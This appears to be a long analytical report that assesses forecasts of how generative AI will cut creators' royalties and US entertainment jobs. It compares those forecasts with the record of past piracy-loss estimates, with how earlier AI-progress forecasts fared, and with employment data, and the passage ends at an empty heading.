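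Spain's forecast is the best candidate for independent evidence because Know Media used a different method, but it was still connected to the earlier forecasts. In March 2024, nine months before SGAE's survey began, Goldmedia's managing director presented the German and French results at a congress organised by SGAE, according to La Estrella del Loa's *Industria de la música perdería unos US$2.700 millones por la IA* (2024). SGAE's study also reprints Goldmedia's forecast for the AI music market. This doesn't show that Know Media aimed for a number near 27%, but its scenarios ranged from 20% to 31%, so one of them was likely to be close to the earlier forecasts.

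The Spanish and CISAC figures also agree less than they seem to, because they differ on where the money will be lost. In its 28% scenario for Spain, Know Media put the loss at 25% for digital royalties, 35% for broadcasting and 36% for public performance. In PMP Strategy's forecast for CISAC, digital royalties lost the most. At least one forecast must be quite wrong about the breakdown, even if both turn out to be right about the total.

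The studies agree that generic background music is most at risk and concerts are least at risk. This ranking is more believable than the forecast percentages because it doesn't depend on a guessed rate, and because the Spanish members gave similar answers, with 77% seeing a risk of replacement in background music for shops and bars and only 5% in live music.

### From CISAC to UNESCO

In February 2026, UNESCO published a new edition of *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity*, its main report on cultural policy, which covers more than 120 countries. It included projected losses by 2028 of 24% for music creators and 21% for film and television creators, the same figures as CISAC's. Tsimitakis (2026), in *AI set to slash creators’ revenues by up to 24% by 2028*, explained that UNESCO was citing economic projections, but other readers could easily have taken the figures for UNESCO's own. For example,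 the headline of UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) presents the decline as UNESCO's finding.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI and summarises it automatically. Its entries include *Australian musicians warn generative AI puts 23% of revenue at risk* (2024) and *UNESCO Warns of AI-Driven Revenue Losses in Creative Industries* (2026). The OECD states that these entries don't represent its official views. They look like unrelated warnings from musicians and the United Nations, but collecting societies paid for both forecasts.

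Several qualifications disappeared as the figures spread, most importantly the baseline. UN News wrote that music creators could see their revenues "fall by 24 per cent", but PMP Strategy's forecast puts those revenues slightly higher in 2028 than in 2023. Complete Music Update's *AI-generated music will suck €4 billion a year away from music creators* pointed out that "music creators" in a CISAC study means songwriters, and that recording artists would have losses of their own. By contrast, heise online's *AI study* described music-sector employees losing almost a quarter of their income.

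Journalists also misdescribed the figures. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, attributed the 23% to APRA AMCOS's survey, which makes a consultancy's estimate sound like something 4,200 musicians reported. Creative Industries News turned SGAE's forecast of a loss of about €100m in 2028 into a loss of about €100m *per year*, which contradicts the total of €160–180m for 2025 to 2028 that it gave in the same sentence.

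The commissioning bodies are partly responsible. CISAC's press release had already left out the baseline, and Goldmedia wrote "27%", a central estimate, in one place and "up to 27%", an upper limit, in another.

### What the forecasts were meant to show

The studies can be defended as conditional forecasts. CISAC gave its figures for "an unchanged regulatory framework", and HBS Economics assumed no political or market intervention in Denmark. GEMA said that Goldmedia's study was intended to advance the discussion about paying authors a fair share of AI revenue. On this view, the forecasts estimate the losses if AI companies never have to pay for the music they use, so small losses after governments require licences would not prove them wrong.

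This is a reasonable use of a forecast, and the reports mostly use careful words such as "at risk" and "potential damage". But it works only if licensing could prevent or make up for most of the loss, and the studies don't estimate how much licensing would recover. Based on their own figures, it would probably recover much less than the total. Goldmedia expected AI music companies to earn about $3.1bn worldwide in 2028. If they paid creators 30% of that, creators would receive about $930m worldwide, less than the €950m that Goldmedia expected them to lose in Germany and France alone.

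The CISAC study gives a similar result. PMP Strategy expected AI music services to take in about €4bn in 2028, and 30% of that would cover less than a third of the €3.8bn loss. To make up the rest, creators would also need a share of what AI tracks earn on streaming services and elsewhere. Licence fees could also reduce the loss by making AI music more expensive, but a café owner might still prefer a licensed AI playlist to human-made music.

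Governments therefore need a different calculation from the one the collecting societies paid for. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to assess the economic impact of four policies on AI training: leaving the law unchanged, strengthening copyright so that developers always need a licence, letting developers copy works freely, or letting them copy works unless the owner objects. The UK government's assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts no monetary value on any policy's costs or benefits and names no preferred option. The government said this was because the evidence was changing too fast, and it commissioned research on licensing and on how creative businesses use AI.

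The UK government was more willing to put numbers on AI's benefits than on creators' losses. Its executive summary includes an estimate that the British AI sector could contribute £20–90bn to the economy in 2030, and another, which it calls highly uncertain, that AI adoption could add £55–140bn, but no estimate of creators' losses. Later, the government acknowledges that AI could "capture a growing share of value traditionally earned by creators and right holders", but doesn't say how large that share might be.

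The 24% figure could not have filled this gap even if it were exactly right, because it compares a world with AI to a world without it, and AI exists under all four British options. Ministers would need to know how much more creators would earn under one option than under another, and none of the five forecasts contains that number.

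## How earlier forecasts of piracy losses and AI progress turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2028 yet, but we can check earlier forecasts on similar questions. In 2010, consultants working for rights holders predicted how much internet piracy would cost Europe's creative industries by 2015, and they expected piracy to grow much faster than it did. More recently, most researchers and professional forecasters who made predictions about AI underestimated how fast it would improve. Taken alone, the piracy record would be a reason to lower today's forecasts of creators' losses, and the AI record would be a reason to raise them.

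### The piracy forecast for 2015

In *Building a Digital Economy* (2010), the Paris firm TERA Consultants estimated that piracy of music, films, television series and software caused the EU to lose about €10bn in retail sales and more than 185,000 jobs in 2008. BASCAP, an anti-piracy initiative of the International Chamber of Commerce, paid for the report. If policy didn't change, TERA expected the yearly loss to reach €32bn by 2015 in one scenario, with 610,000 jobs lost, and €56bn in another, with 1.2 million jobs lost. For comparison, film, television and recorded music employed about 740,000 people in the EU, although the forecast also covered software and suppliers.

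The summary of findings gave only the higher scenario. The Norwegian collecting society TONO repeated the 1.2 million figure the same month in *Piracy a threat to cultural workers* (2010).

TERA Consultants multiplied the number of illegal copies by a displacement rate (which it called a substitution rate) and by a price. For French music, it used 778 million downloaded songs, a rate of 10% and a price of €2.34, which gives a loss of about €182m. To convert lost sales into lost jobs, it assumed that €70,000 of music sales or €85,000 of film and television sales supports one job, then doubled the result to include jobs at suppliers.

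The price in this calculation is questionable. TERA Consultants counted nine in ten lost sales as €1 downloads and the tenth as a whole CD at €14.40, even though the listener had copied only one song. Those CDs make up more than 60% of the French loss. Some people did buy albums to get one song, but the one-in-ten share is an assumption.

The displacement rate was cautious by comparison. At 0.1, it is far below the 0.88 that PMP Strategy's streaming forecast implies.

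The forecast for 2015 depended mostly on TERA Consultants' assumption that piracy losses would rise in step with internet traffic, as forecast by Cisco, a maker of network equipment. In the lower scenario, losses followed file-sharing traffic, which Cisco expected to grow by 18% a year. In the higher one, losses on music, film and television followed all consumer internet traffic, at 34% a year. That traffic included legal video on demand, so a family that gave up piracy and subscribed to a film service would have added to the forecast piracy loss.

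File sharing grew much more slowly than 18% a year. In *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, the economists Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) calculated from Cisco's later reports that the volume of file sharing rose by over 40% between 2008 and 2014. At 18% a year it would have risen by 170%. If losses had followed actual traffic, TERA Consultants' method would have given about €14bn for 2014 instead of €30bn. The comparison is rough, since the two figures may not cover the same countries.

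The job forecast is harder to check. TERA Consultants' follow-up study, *The economic contribution of the creative industries to EU GDP and employment* (2014), measured how employment had changed between 2008 and 2011. According to Joe Karaganis, a researcher who had criticised the first study and reviewed the second on the website infojustice, the firm compared employment in the creative industries with two baselines, the whole economy and the faster-growing service sector, and attributed the entire gap to piracy. This gave a range of 64,089 to 955,125 lost jobs. The 2010 forecast implied 165,000 to 304,000 additional losses over those three years, but the new range was wide enough to include almost any outcome.

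Karaganis also looked at individual industries. Employment in film and television, which piracy affected heavily, grew by roughly 6% between 2008 and 2011, while publishing, which was much less exposed to piracy, lost 9% of its jobs. The fall in creative employment was therefore a poor measure of piracy's effect, though film and television might have grown faster without piracy. It would be easy to make the same mistake with AI by blaming it for jobs that studios cut because of high interest rates or because audiences moved to YouTube.

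### How many sales file sharing replaced

Economists have argued for two decades about how illegal downloading affects album sales. The simplest approach, comparing the sales of heavily and rarely downloaded albums, fails because popular albums have both more downloads and more sales.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, used German school holidays, which changed the number of downloads without changing how much people wanted an album. In 2002, German students supplied many of the files that Americans downloaded, so when more of them were at home, more files were online and Americans could download faster. The study matched 1.75 million downloads from two file-sharing servers over 17 weeks to weekly US sales of 680 albums.

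"The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales" found no statistically significant effect of file sharing on sales. Its least precise results ruled out losses of more than 24.1 million albums a year, or 3% of sales, which is less than a third of the decline in 2002. The paper concluded that most downloaders would not have bought the music anyway. In support, it cited a 43% fall in CD spending between 1999 and 2004 among households without a computer. But these households were a smaller and probably poorer group by 2004, which weakens this evidence.

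The economist Stan Liebowitz attacked the use of German holidays in *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test*. He calculated that, on the published estimates, American file sharing would have dropped to zero if all German secondary students had been in school. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf replied that a few heavily downloaded albums drive the large holiday effect. They added that the result holds when the Christmas period is excluded, and that the German share of users in their data (13.5%) is close to an outside measurement (12.6%).

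Even if they are right, their study covers one autumn when downloading a song was slow and often failed. A small effect in 2002 was therefore weak evidence about piracy losses in 2008. Similarly, steady royalties in 2025 are weak evidence about creative workers' income in 2028.

Other researchers found larger effects. Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel surveyed American college students and found that every five albums the students downloaded replaced one purchase, although the biggest hits showed no effect. Using European survey data, Alejandro Zentner estimated that file sharing reduced the probability of buying music by 30%. Seung-Hyun Hong attributed 20% of the fall in American music spending in 2000 to the file-sharing service Napster. Liebowitz estimated that Americans would have bought 3.55 albums each in 2003 without file sharing, instead of 2.28, a loss of about 36%.

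A percentage fall in sales is different from a displacement rate, which is the number of sales lost per copy made. Suppose shops in a country would have sold 100 albums, but people copied 200 and the shops sold 80. Sales fell by 20%, but the displacement rate is 20 out of 200, or 0.1. TERA Consultants overlooked this distinction when they wrote that most studies had found substitution rates of 10–30%. Most of the percentages in their table of studies are falls in total sales or in the chance of buying. Their choice of 10% may still have been reasonable, but the studies didn't support it in the way they claimed.

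In *The Metric is the Message*, Liebowitz argued that most estimates, once converted to a common scale, imply that file sharing caused the entire fall in record sales. He considered this the most important result and argued that the lack of a common measure had hidden it.

By a rough calculation, file sharing could explain the whole fall in American CD shipments between 2000 and 2005 only if each album downloaded displaced almost 0.8 of a sale. Yearly shipments fell by about 235 million over that period. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf wrote that American households were swapping more than 300 million files a month. If all of these were songs, at twelve to an album, that is about 300 million albums a year. At Rob and Waldfogel's rate of 0.2 lost sales per album downloaded, file sharing would explain about 60 million of the lost shipments, or a quarter. The file count is uncertain, though, and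 if it was much too low, a modest displacement rate could explain most of the fall.

### Loss figures that nobody could check

While economists argued about methods, officials were quoting figures that had no known method at all. In 2008 the US Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to look into estimates of the harm from counterfeit and pirated goods. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2010) traced three popular figures back to the agencies that had supposedly produced them:

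- The FBI had no record of how it arrived at a loss of $200–250bn a year for American businesses.
- The customs agency had told its staff to stop using its own figure of $200bn and 750,000 jobs, but another part of the same government department still used it.
- The Federal Trade Commission could find no trace of a $3bn loss in car parts that an industry association had attributed to it.

GAO described piracy as a sizeable problem but found that its total effect on the economy was difficult or impossible to quantify.

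GAO also explained that it makes sense to assume a displacement rate of 1 only when the fake is almost identical to the original and the buyer pays full price without knowing it is a fake. This test works well for AI. A subscriber who plays a "Morning Coffee" playlist pays the usual monthly price, may not notice that a track is AI-generated, and is satisfied with music that is only roughly similar. A shopkeeper who generates a nearly free picture for a flyer knows it is AI-generated and might not have paid for a drawing. A forecaster should therefore expect a much higher displacement rate for the playlist than for the flyer.

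The choice of price can distort a loss estimate even more. Customs officers once seized about 253,000 counterfeit DVDs with a suggested retail price of more than $7.1m and a domestic value of about $205,000. Depending on which figure is used, estimates of the loss from those discs could differ by a factor of about 35, before considering how many people would have bought the real film.

Ian Hargreaves, a former journalist who led a review of intellectual property for the British government, popularised the word "lobbynomics", according to The Register's *Lobbynomics* (2015). He used it for statistics that lobbyists produce to support their arguments, using private data that outsiders can't verify. His team spent four months gathering evidence and did not find a single British survey of online piracy that was demonstrably robust. They also examined TERA Consultants' study for BASCAP and judged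 that it probably overstated the losses.

### The industry's reply

Rights holders can answer that the losses were real even if the estimates were flawed. Global sales of recorded music peaked in 1999. European retail sales, including those from download shops, fell by 26% between 2004 and 2008. Revenue declined for more than a decade before recovering in the mid-2010s. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf accept that piracy contributed to the fall, but not that it was the main cause. They think economists have paid too little attention to new music formats. Listeners could now buy one song for a dollar instead of a whole album.

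Recorded music now earns more than ever in nominal terms, mainly because listeners have moved to streaming subscriptions. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee for almost all music, so downloading another song illegally saves nothing. Subscriptions also brought in people who wanted music but wouldn't pay the price of a CD. In Rob and Waldfogel's survey, students valued the albums they had bought at $15.91 and the ones they had downloaded at $10.66, which was less than a CD cost in a shop.

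Rights holders can also defend TERA Consultants' forecast on the grounds that it assumed unchanged policy. Record companies sued thousands of file sharers, and courts shut down several services. Rights holders can argue that services like Spotify paid for licences only because copyright law gave them no alternative, and that the forecast described a world without that pressure. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain the error in Cisco's forecasts of traffic growth, which weren't about copyright policy. It also doesn't show how much of the recovery came from enforcement and how much from a better product.

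The recovery also came too late for many workers. A sound engineer who lost a job in 2005 got nothing from the growth of streaming in 2018. A forecast can overestimate an industry's long-term losses and still be right about its workers' losses in the first ten years.

Another common objection to piracy forecasts is even less reassuring for creators. In *Piracy and Jobs in Europe*, a note from the Social Science Research Council, Karaganis pointed out that people who save money on CDs spend it on other things, so the whole economy doesn't lose what the music industry loses. He also argued that much of the loss from piracy in Europe fell on American companies, because Hollywood studios controlled 80% of the EU film market. Both arguments are good reasons to doubt a forecast of total job losses. But forecasts of AI's effect on royalties are about the songwriter's income, which doesn't recover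 when listeners spend their savings on restaurant meals.

### Who paid for the forecasts

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group of software companies, paid the research firm IDC to forecast the benefits of reducing software piracy. According to TERA Consultants, IDC calculated that cutting the British piracy rate by ten percentage points would add $794m in IT spending and create 3,161 jobs. The forecast holds only if most people who give up an illegal copy then buy a licence, rather than switching to free software or doing without. Forecasts of large piracy losses rely on the same displacement assumption.

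Supporters of weaker copyright have had optimistic numbers too. Hargreaves's own proposals could add up to £7.9bn to the British economy, according to *Hargreaves* (Mann, 2011). The government commissioned his review, but technology companies stood to gain from some of its recommendations. Part of the expected benefit depended on decisions that British ministers couldn't make alone. The review estimated that removing barriers between EU countries could be worth over £2bn a year to Britain by 2020, but Britain left the EU that year. The Register later used the word "lobbynomics" to criticise EU proposals that it thought favoured Silicon Valley.

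Critics of piracy forecasts weren't neutral either. Karaganis wrote his note for SSRC at the request of European digital rights groups. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf acknowledged funding from universities, which makes a direct interest less likely, but their result has drawn more criticism than most.

In these cases, sponsors' interests seem to have influenced which estimate made the headline more than how the estimates were calculated. TERA Consultants calculated a low and a high scenario and put the high one first, and "up to £7.9bn" is also the top of a range. Looking for the lower estimate is therefore a quick way to correct for sponsorship.

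Whether a forecast's inputs are published matters more to its credibility than who paid for it. TERA Consultants published the prices, rates and numbers of copies it used for each country, so others could find the weak points. That isn't possible with Goldmedia's forecast, which gives a single total for Germany and France.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The people who forecast AI progress often had no financial stake in the result, and many of them erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best track records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but Todd thinks anyone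 who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
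| Length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

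Forecasts were furthest off about what AI can do. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. People underestimated the use of AI by much less, and they were right to expect little change in employment so far. Creators' income depends on use and employment, where the forecasts were better.

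Forecasters in an earlier survey underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue by a factor of about two, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Revenue is closely related to income, but much of this money comes from programmers and office workers, so it is weak evidence of how many people will pay for generated songs.

Todd's scoring is weaker because he chose which forecasts to include, and some of them are his own. The errors also had a common cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, wrongly expected it to slow down again. These errors are therefore closer to a single surprise than to dozens of independent ones, and they don't guarantee that the next forecasts will also be too low.

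Forecasters who expected very fast progress, by contrast, overestimated it. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create it, found that progress by early 2026 had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later revised that figure to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%.

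### Applying both records to creators' income

In TERA Consultants' lower scenario, file sharing grew by 2014 to nearly twice its actual level, while AI forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Halving a forecast of creators' losses because of the piracy record and then doubling it because of the AI record would leave it unchanged, but the two corrections apply to different parts of the calculation.

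Earlier AI forecasts mostly covered the quality and use of AI output. Forecasts based on the software of 2024, such as PMP Strategy's for video, probably underestimate how much AI has improved. Their adoption figures need a smaller adjustment, because earlier adoption forecasts were more accurate.

Most of the evidence on piracy suggests that people would have bought only a fraction of what they got for free. This is a good reason to be sceptical of a displacement rate close to 1 unless a royalty pool or GAO's three conditions justify it. The music industry did adapt to piracy by finding a new way to charge, but that took about 15 years. CISAC's forecast covers only four, so adaptation is a better reason to doubt forecasts for 2040 than forecasts for 2028.

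Adapting to AI is also harder for some creators than adapting to piracy was. People who illegally downloaded an album still wanted that band's music, might buy a concert ticket, and could later become paying subscribers. But someone who plays a generated track at a dinner party isn't looking for a particular musician, so a better subscription service can't win them back in the same way. Well-known artists can probably rely on the piracy precedent more than composers of background music can, since most listeners never knew those composers' names.

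## The forecast of 204,000 disrupted US entertainment jobs by 2026

CISAC's forecast runs until 2028, but CVL Economics ran its survey at the end of 2023 and asked about the next three years, which are now over. The firm's figure of 203,800 disrupted jobs is close to the more than 200,000 jobs that US creative industries have lost since 2022, but this is mostly a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things in different industries over different periods.

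### How 300 answers became 203,800 jobs

Four organisations commissioned the study: the Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association, the National Cartoonists Society Foundation and the Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance that advocates for human creators in the debate about AI. The Animation Guild planned to use the results in contract negotiations with studios, according to the Los Angeles Times.

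CVL Economics surveyed 96 top executives, 100 senior executives and 104 middle managers between 17 November and 22 December 2023. These respondents were in one respect better sources than the collecting societies behind the CISAC forecast, because studio managers decide whom to hire.

The firm asked managers whether AI would consolidate job titles, replace them or do neither over the next three years, and what percentage of jobs it would affect. Almost two-thirds expected consolidation or replacement. CVL Economics turned the answers into a "displacement score" for each industry, then combined the scores with employment statistics, job adverts and data on the skills each occupation requires. It didn't publish the scores, the formula or the average percentage that managers gave. If two-thirds expected an effect, and those managers thought it would reach a quarter of jobs on average, the result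 would be close to the published 16%, but many other combinations would give the same figure.

| Industry | Jobs in 2023 | Disrupted by 2026 | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and animation | 555,000 | 118,500 | 21.4% | 150 |
| Games | 390,500 | 52,400 | 13.4% | 60 |
| Music and sound recording | 21,300 | 1,800 | 8.4% | 60 |
| Newspapers, magazines and books | about 300,000 | about 31,000 | about 10% | 30 |
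| Total | about 1.27 million | 203,800 | 16.1% | 300 |

(CVL Economics didn't publish the publishing row or the total number of jobs. Both follow from its other figures. The film row includes answers from broadcasters, and the games row includes answers from streaming and social media companies.)

Some answers suggest that managers replied loosely. Three-quarters said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, but only 25% of firms had an AI programme in place, and another 47% were still planning or starting one. Games companies had adopted AI most widely, yet they expected a smaller share of disrupted jobs than film companies did. Perhaps managers with more experience of the software knew its limits better, but a sample of 60 is too small to confirm that. Respondents also worried less about writers and actors than about other workers. Adam Fowler, CVL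 Economics' founding partner, told the Los Angeles Times that he suspected the protections in the writers' and actors' new union contracts had influenced the answers.

The definition of a disrupted job is also loose. The Los Angeles Times described disruption as changes to a job's tasks, but in the study's chapter on film, a job is disrupted when AI affects enough of its tasks for employers to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. CVL Economics said in its conclusion that the total "doesn't necessarily translate to 204,000 job losses".

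The forecast also covers only jobs that existed in 2023, although 94% of respondents expected AI to create new roles in their organisations. It is therefore a gross figure. If a company cut ten storyboard artists and hired ten people to supervise AI tools, the forecast would rise by ten even though the company's total employment stayed the same.

### What happened to film jobs

The US government's Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of payroll jobs in each industry every month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) puts film and video production at a peak of 289,100 jobs in October 2022 and at 185,200 in February 2026, a fall of 36%. The monthly figures show that this was not one steady decline:

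| Period | Jobs at the start | Jobs at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2023 | 289,100 | 233,400 | −55,700 |
| January to April 2023 | 233,400 | 251,800 | +18,400 |
| April to October 2023 (writers' and actors' strikes) | 251,800 | 204,100 | −47,700 |
| October 2023 to February 2024 (return to work) | 204,100 | 232,800 | +28,700 |
| February 2024 to February 2026 | 232,800 | 185,200 | −47,600 |

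The sharpest fall came first, between November 2022 and January 2023, when the industry lost more than 52,000 jobs. This was months before the writers went on strike. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and no studio can have replaced a fifth of its workforce with a chatbot within weeks. Some of the drop may come from the Bureau's seasonal adjustment, but cuts to streaming budgets are a more likely cause than AI.

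The size of the job loss also depends on the starting date. Production had employed about 240,000 people for most of the years before the pandemic, then hired heavily as streaming services competed for new series. By February 2026, the industry had lost 104,000 jobs since its October 2022 peak and about 60,000 since February 2020.

Of the job losses, AI could most plausibly explain those since February 2024. They came after the strikes, while video and sound software was improving quickly, and amounted to a fifth of the remaining jobs. But studios faced other pressures during those two years, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI was the cause.

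### Why similar totals don't confirm the forecast

Politano, who writes about US economic data, counted the 200,000 lost jobs over roughly the four years to September 2026, but CVL Economics' forecast starts from 2023 employment. By December 2023, when the survey ended, film and video production had already lost 61,000 jobs, or 59% of its total decline up to February 2026. Those losses came before the forecast period, so they can't count towards the forecast.

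Politano's count and the forecast also cover different industries. The count includes graphic design, which the forecast doesn't treat as an industry, and more than 70,000 of the losses counted are in publishing. A quarter of the forecast concerns games, for which the Bureau has no separate category.

Official job categories can also mislead. *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026) breaks down job losses in the "information" sector, which contains film, publishing, broadcasting and several technology industries. It reports that film and sound recording lost 126,300 jobs between November 2022 and August 2026, and publishing lost 82,700. But "film and sound recording" includes cinemas, and "publishing" includes software companies. The Bureau counted 880,000 publishing jobs in 2026, whereas CVL Economics' figures imply only about 300,000 at newspapers, magazines and book publishers.

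Cloud Y's total of 291,700 lost media jobs also seems too high. It implies that broadcasting lost 82,700 jobs, exactly as many as publishing, and that the separate industries together lost more jobs than the whole sector. Subtracting the other industries' losses from the sector's decline gives a loss of about 40,000 jobs in broadcasting and about 250,000 across the three media industries.

The forecast would have been too high as a prediction of job losses. Film and video production lost about 43,000 jobs from December 2023 to February 2026, and film and sound recording as a whole lost roughly 10,000 more in the following months. CVL Economics counted 555,000 film and television jobs, so it must have included part of broadcasting. Adding all 40,000 broadcasting jobs lost since 2022 brings the total to about 93,000, a rough upper limit on losses from AI. That is still fewer than the 118,500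 jobs that CVL Economics expected AI to disrupt.

That doesn't refute the forecast, because people can keep disrupted jobs. Suppose a post-production company with 50 employees expects AI to take over much of the work of ten of them. Three years later it has 40 employees, which seems to confirm the prediction. But it may have let ten other people go because a streaming service cancelled two series, while the ten whose work it expected to change are still there, using new software. Testing the forecast properly would require asking the same employers what happened to each job. Neither side's evidence includes such a survey.

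Payroll figures leave out most freelancers, so they could hide losses or exaggerate them. FRED's *Employment for Information* (2025) gives an official index for film and sound recording that includes many self-employed workers. The index fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2024, while payroll jobs in film production and cinemas fell by about 15%. The two measures don't cover exactly the same businesses, but the gap is consistent with a shift from salaried to freelance work. For example, if a film editor loses a staff job and then freelances for the same studio by the day, payroll figures show a lost job.

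### Other causes of the losses

Strikes explain the 2023 dip well but don't explain the later decline nearly as well. Production had regained its January 2023 level by February 2024, then began to fall again. The Bureau says strikes contributed to a downward trend that has lasted into 2026. The strikes may have had a lasting effect if studios restarted fewer projects than they had stopped, but that would be as much a budget decision as a result of the strikes.

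Those budgets had been unusually large. Streaming services spent heavily on new series while competing for subscribers in the "Peak TV" years, lost money because subscriptions didn't cover the cost, and then commissioned much less. These losses fit the timing of the cuts better than AI does, since the cuts began before studios had useful AI tools. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the information sector, with over-hiring in the pandemic, a correction, and then AI. It adds that many of the workers now do similar work at workplaces in other official categories.

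Production has also moved abroad. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* reports the findings of a study that several Hollywood unions commissioned. The share of major studios' television episodes filmed at least partly in the United States fell from 96% to 70%. The share of cast and crew who worked on such productions fell from 86% to 58% in television and from 72% to 43% in film.

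If the studios had kept the same number of employees worldwide, a fall from 86% to 58% would have removed a third of American television jobs, about as much as production has fallen since its peak. The effect since 2022 depends on how much of the shift happened after that year. The unions want government help to keep production in the country, so they have a stake in this explanation, just as the Animation Guild had in a forecast about AI.

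Job losses in publishing are the easiest to explain without AI. Newspapers and magazines have been losing jobs for decades, and Politano treats their recent losses as a continuation of that trend. AI could have sped up the decline, but showing that would require comparing recent losses with those expected from the earlier trend.

### The case for AI

Politano argues that the clearest sign of AI's influence is the difference between industries. Every branch of the digital arts has been losing jobs, including some that had been stable for years, while in-person entertainment has kept growing. A weak economy should have hurt both groups, whereas AI can generate pictures and songs but not live performances.

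This is an informal version of difference-in-differences, with in-person entertainment as the unaffected group. It is a poor comparison group for these years because the pandemic closed theatres and cinemas for much longer than it stopped filming. Film production had regained its lost jobs by 2021. Cinemas employed 144,400 people in February 2020, 21,300 that July, and still fewer than 120,000 in early 2026. Other venues may have been rehiring after 2022 while studios were cutting back, which would produce the same gap even if AI had no effect.

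The latest figures don't fit the pattern neatly either. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics table for a month in the second half of 2026, performing arts and spectator sports had lost 12,100 jobs (2%) in a year, while specialised design services, which include graphic design, had gained 4,000 (2.7%). These categories are broad, so theatre companies could be growing while sports teams shrink, and graphic designers could be losing jobs while interior designers gain them. Film and sound recording (−5.6%) and broadcasting (−4.4%) were still shrinking much faster than performing arts and spectator sports.

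Film workers could also lose jobs to AI even if no studio uses it. Politano notes that films and television shows are losing viewing time to material from social media users, who increasingly make it with AI. Moneywise reports that producers of short series for phones can generate a 30-minute show for up to $3,000, while a comparable one with human actors cost up to $300,000. If viewers switch to such series, traditional studios may cut jobs because their audiences have shrunk. Economists could easily blame social media instead of AI, since the studios' accounts would show falling demand.

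### An attempt to separate the causes

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) examines job losses in California, the centre of the US entertainment industry. The state's creative economy lost about 114,000 jobs between late 2022 and 2025, and employment in film, television and sound fell by 29.6%, but the study concludes that AI is not responsible.

It relies first on shift-share analysis, which splits a change in jobs into three parts. Suppose a state loses 200 of its 1,000 film jobs while total national employment grows by 3% and national film employment falls by 12%. The national effect is +30, the number of jobs the state would have gained if its film employment had grown with the national economy. The industry effect is −150, because film employment nationwide did 15 percentage points worse than total employment. The regional effect is the remaining −80, because the state's film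 employment fell by 8 percentage points more than film employment nationwide.

The study attributes half of California's 114,000 losses to industry trends and the other half, 57,000, to conditions in the state, such as high housing and business costs. It also found that California did not do worst in the industries where AI could do the most tasks, so there is little sign that Californian companies lost ground because they replaced workers with AI faster than companies elsewhere.

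But shift-share analysis can't detect an effect that is the same everywhere. If AI had removed film jobs at an equal rate in California, Georgia and New York, the losses would all appear in the industry effect, which the study attributes to restructuring. The analysis is therefore good evidence about why California did worse than other states, but provides very little about why film shrank nationwide.

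In a separate test that bears on the national question, Otis College took the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI on each of three exposure indices and found that their employment had grown faster than the rest of the economy. Writers, artists and software developers had gained jobs since ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers had lost them. This is hard to reconcile with mass replacement, but growth among software developers could outweigh losses among illustrators or sound editors. The indices also have problems, which matter more when forecasters use them to predict losses.

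The interviews offer mixed evidence for the forecast. None of the more than 20 creative professionals interviewed described AI replacing a whole role, and the owner of a visual effects company said one television production needed 15 artists to correct the AI's work, which wiped out the savings. But a video editor said there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor because the company expected the editor to use AI tools instead. That job is lost or at least will go unfilled, which is the kind of entry-level loss that CVL Economics predicted. People still working in the industry are less likely than those who left it to report that AI had replaced them.

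The study comes from an art college, which depends on students believing in creative careers and so has an interest in a reassuring result. Its headline, "Not Because of AI", goes further than its evidence. The study shows that AI is probably not the main cause of California's losses up to 2025, but AI may have had a smaller effect, which could have grown since. By then, 43% of film and sound companies in the study's Census Bureau data used AI in some part of their business, compared with about 26% that used it to produce goods or services in December 2023. The questions differed, so the true increase may be smaller.

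### How a description became a cause

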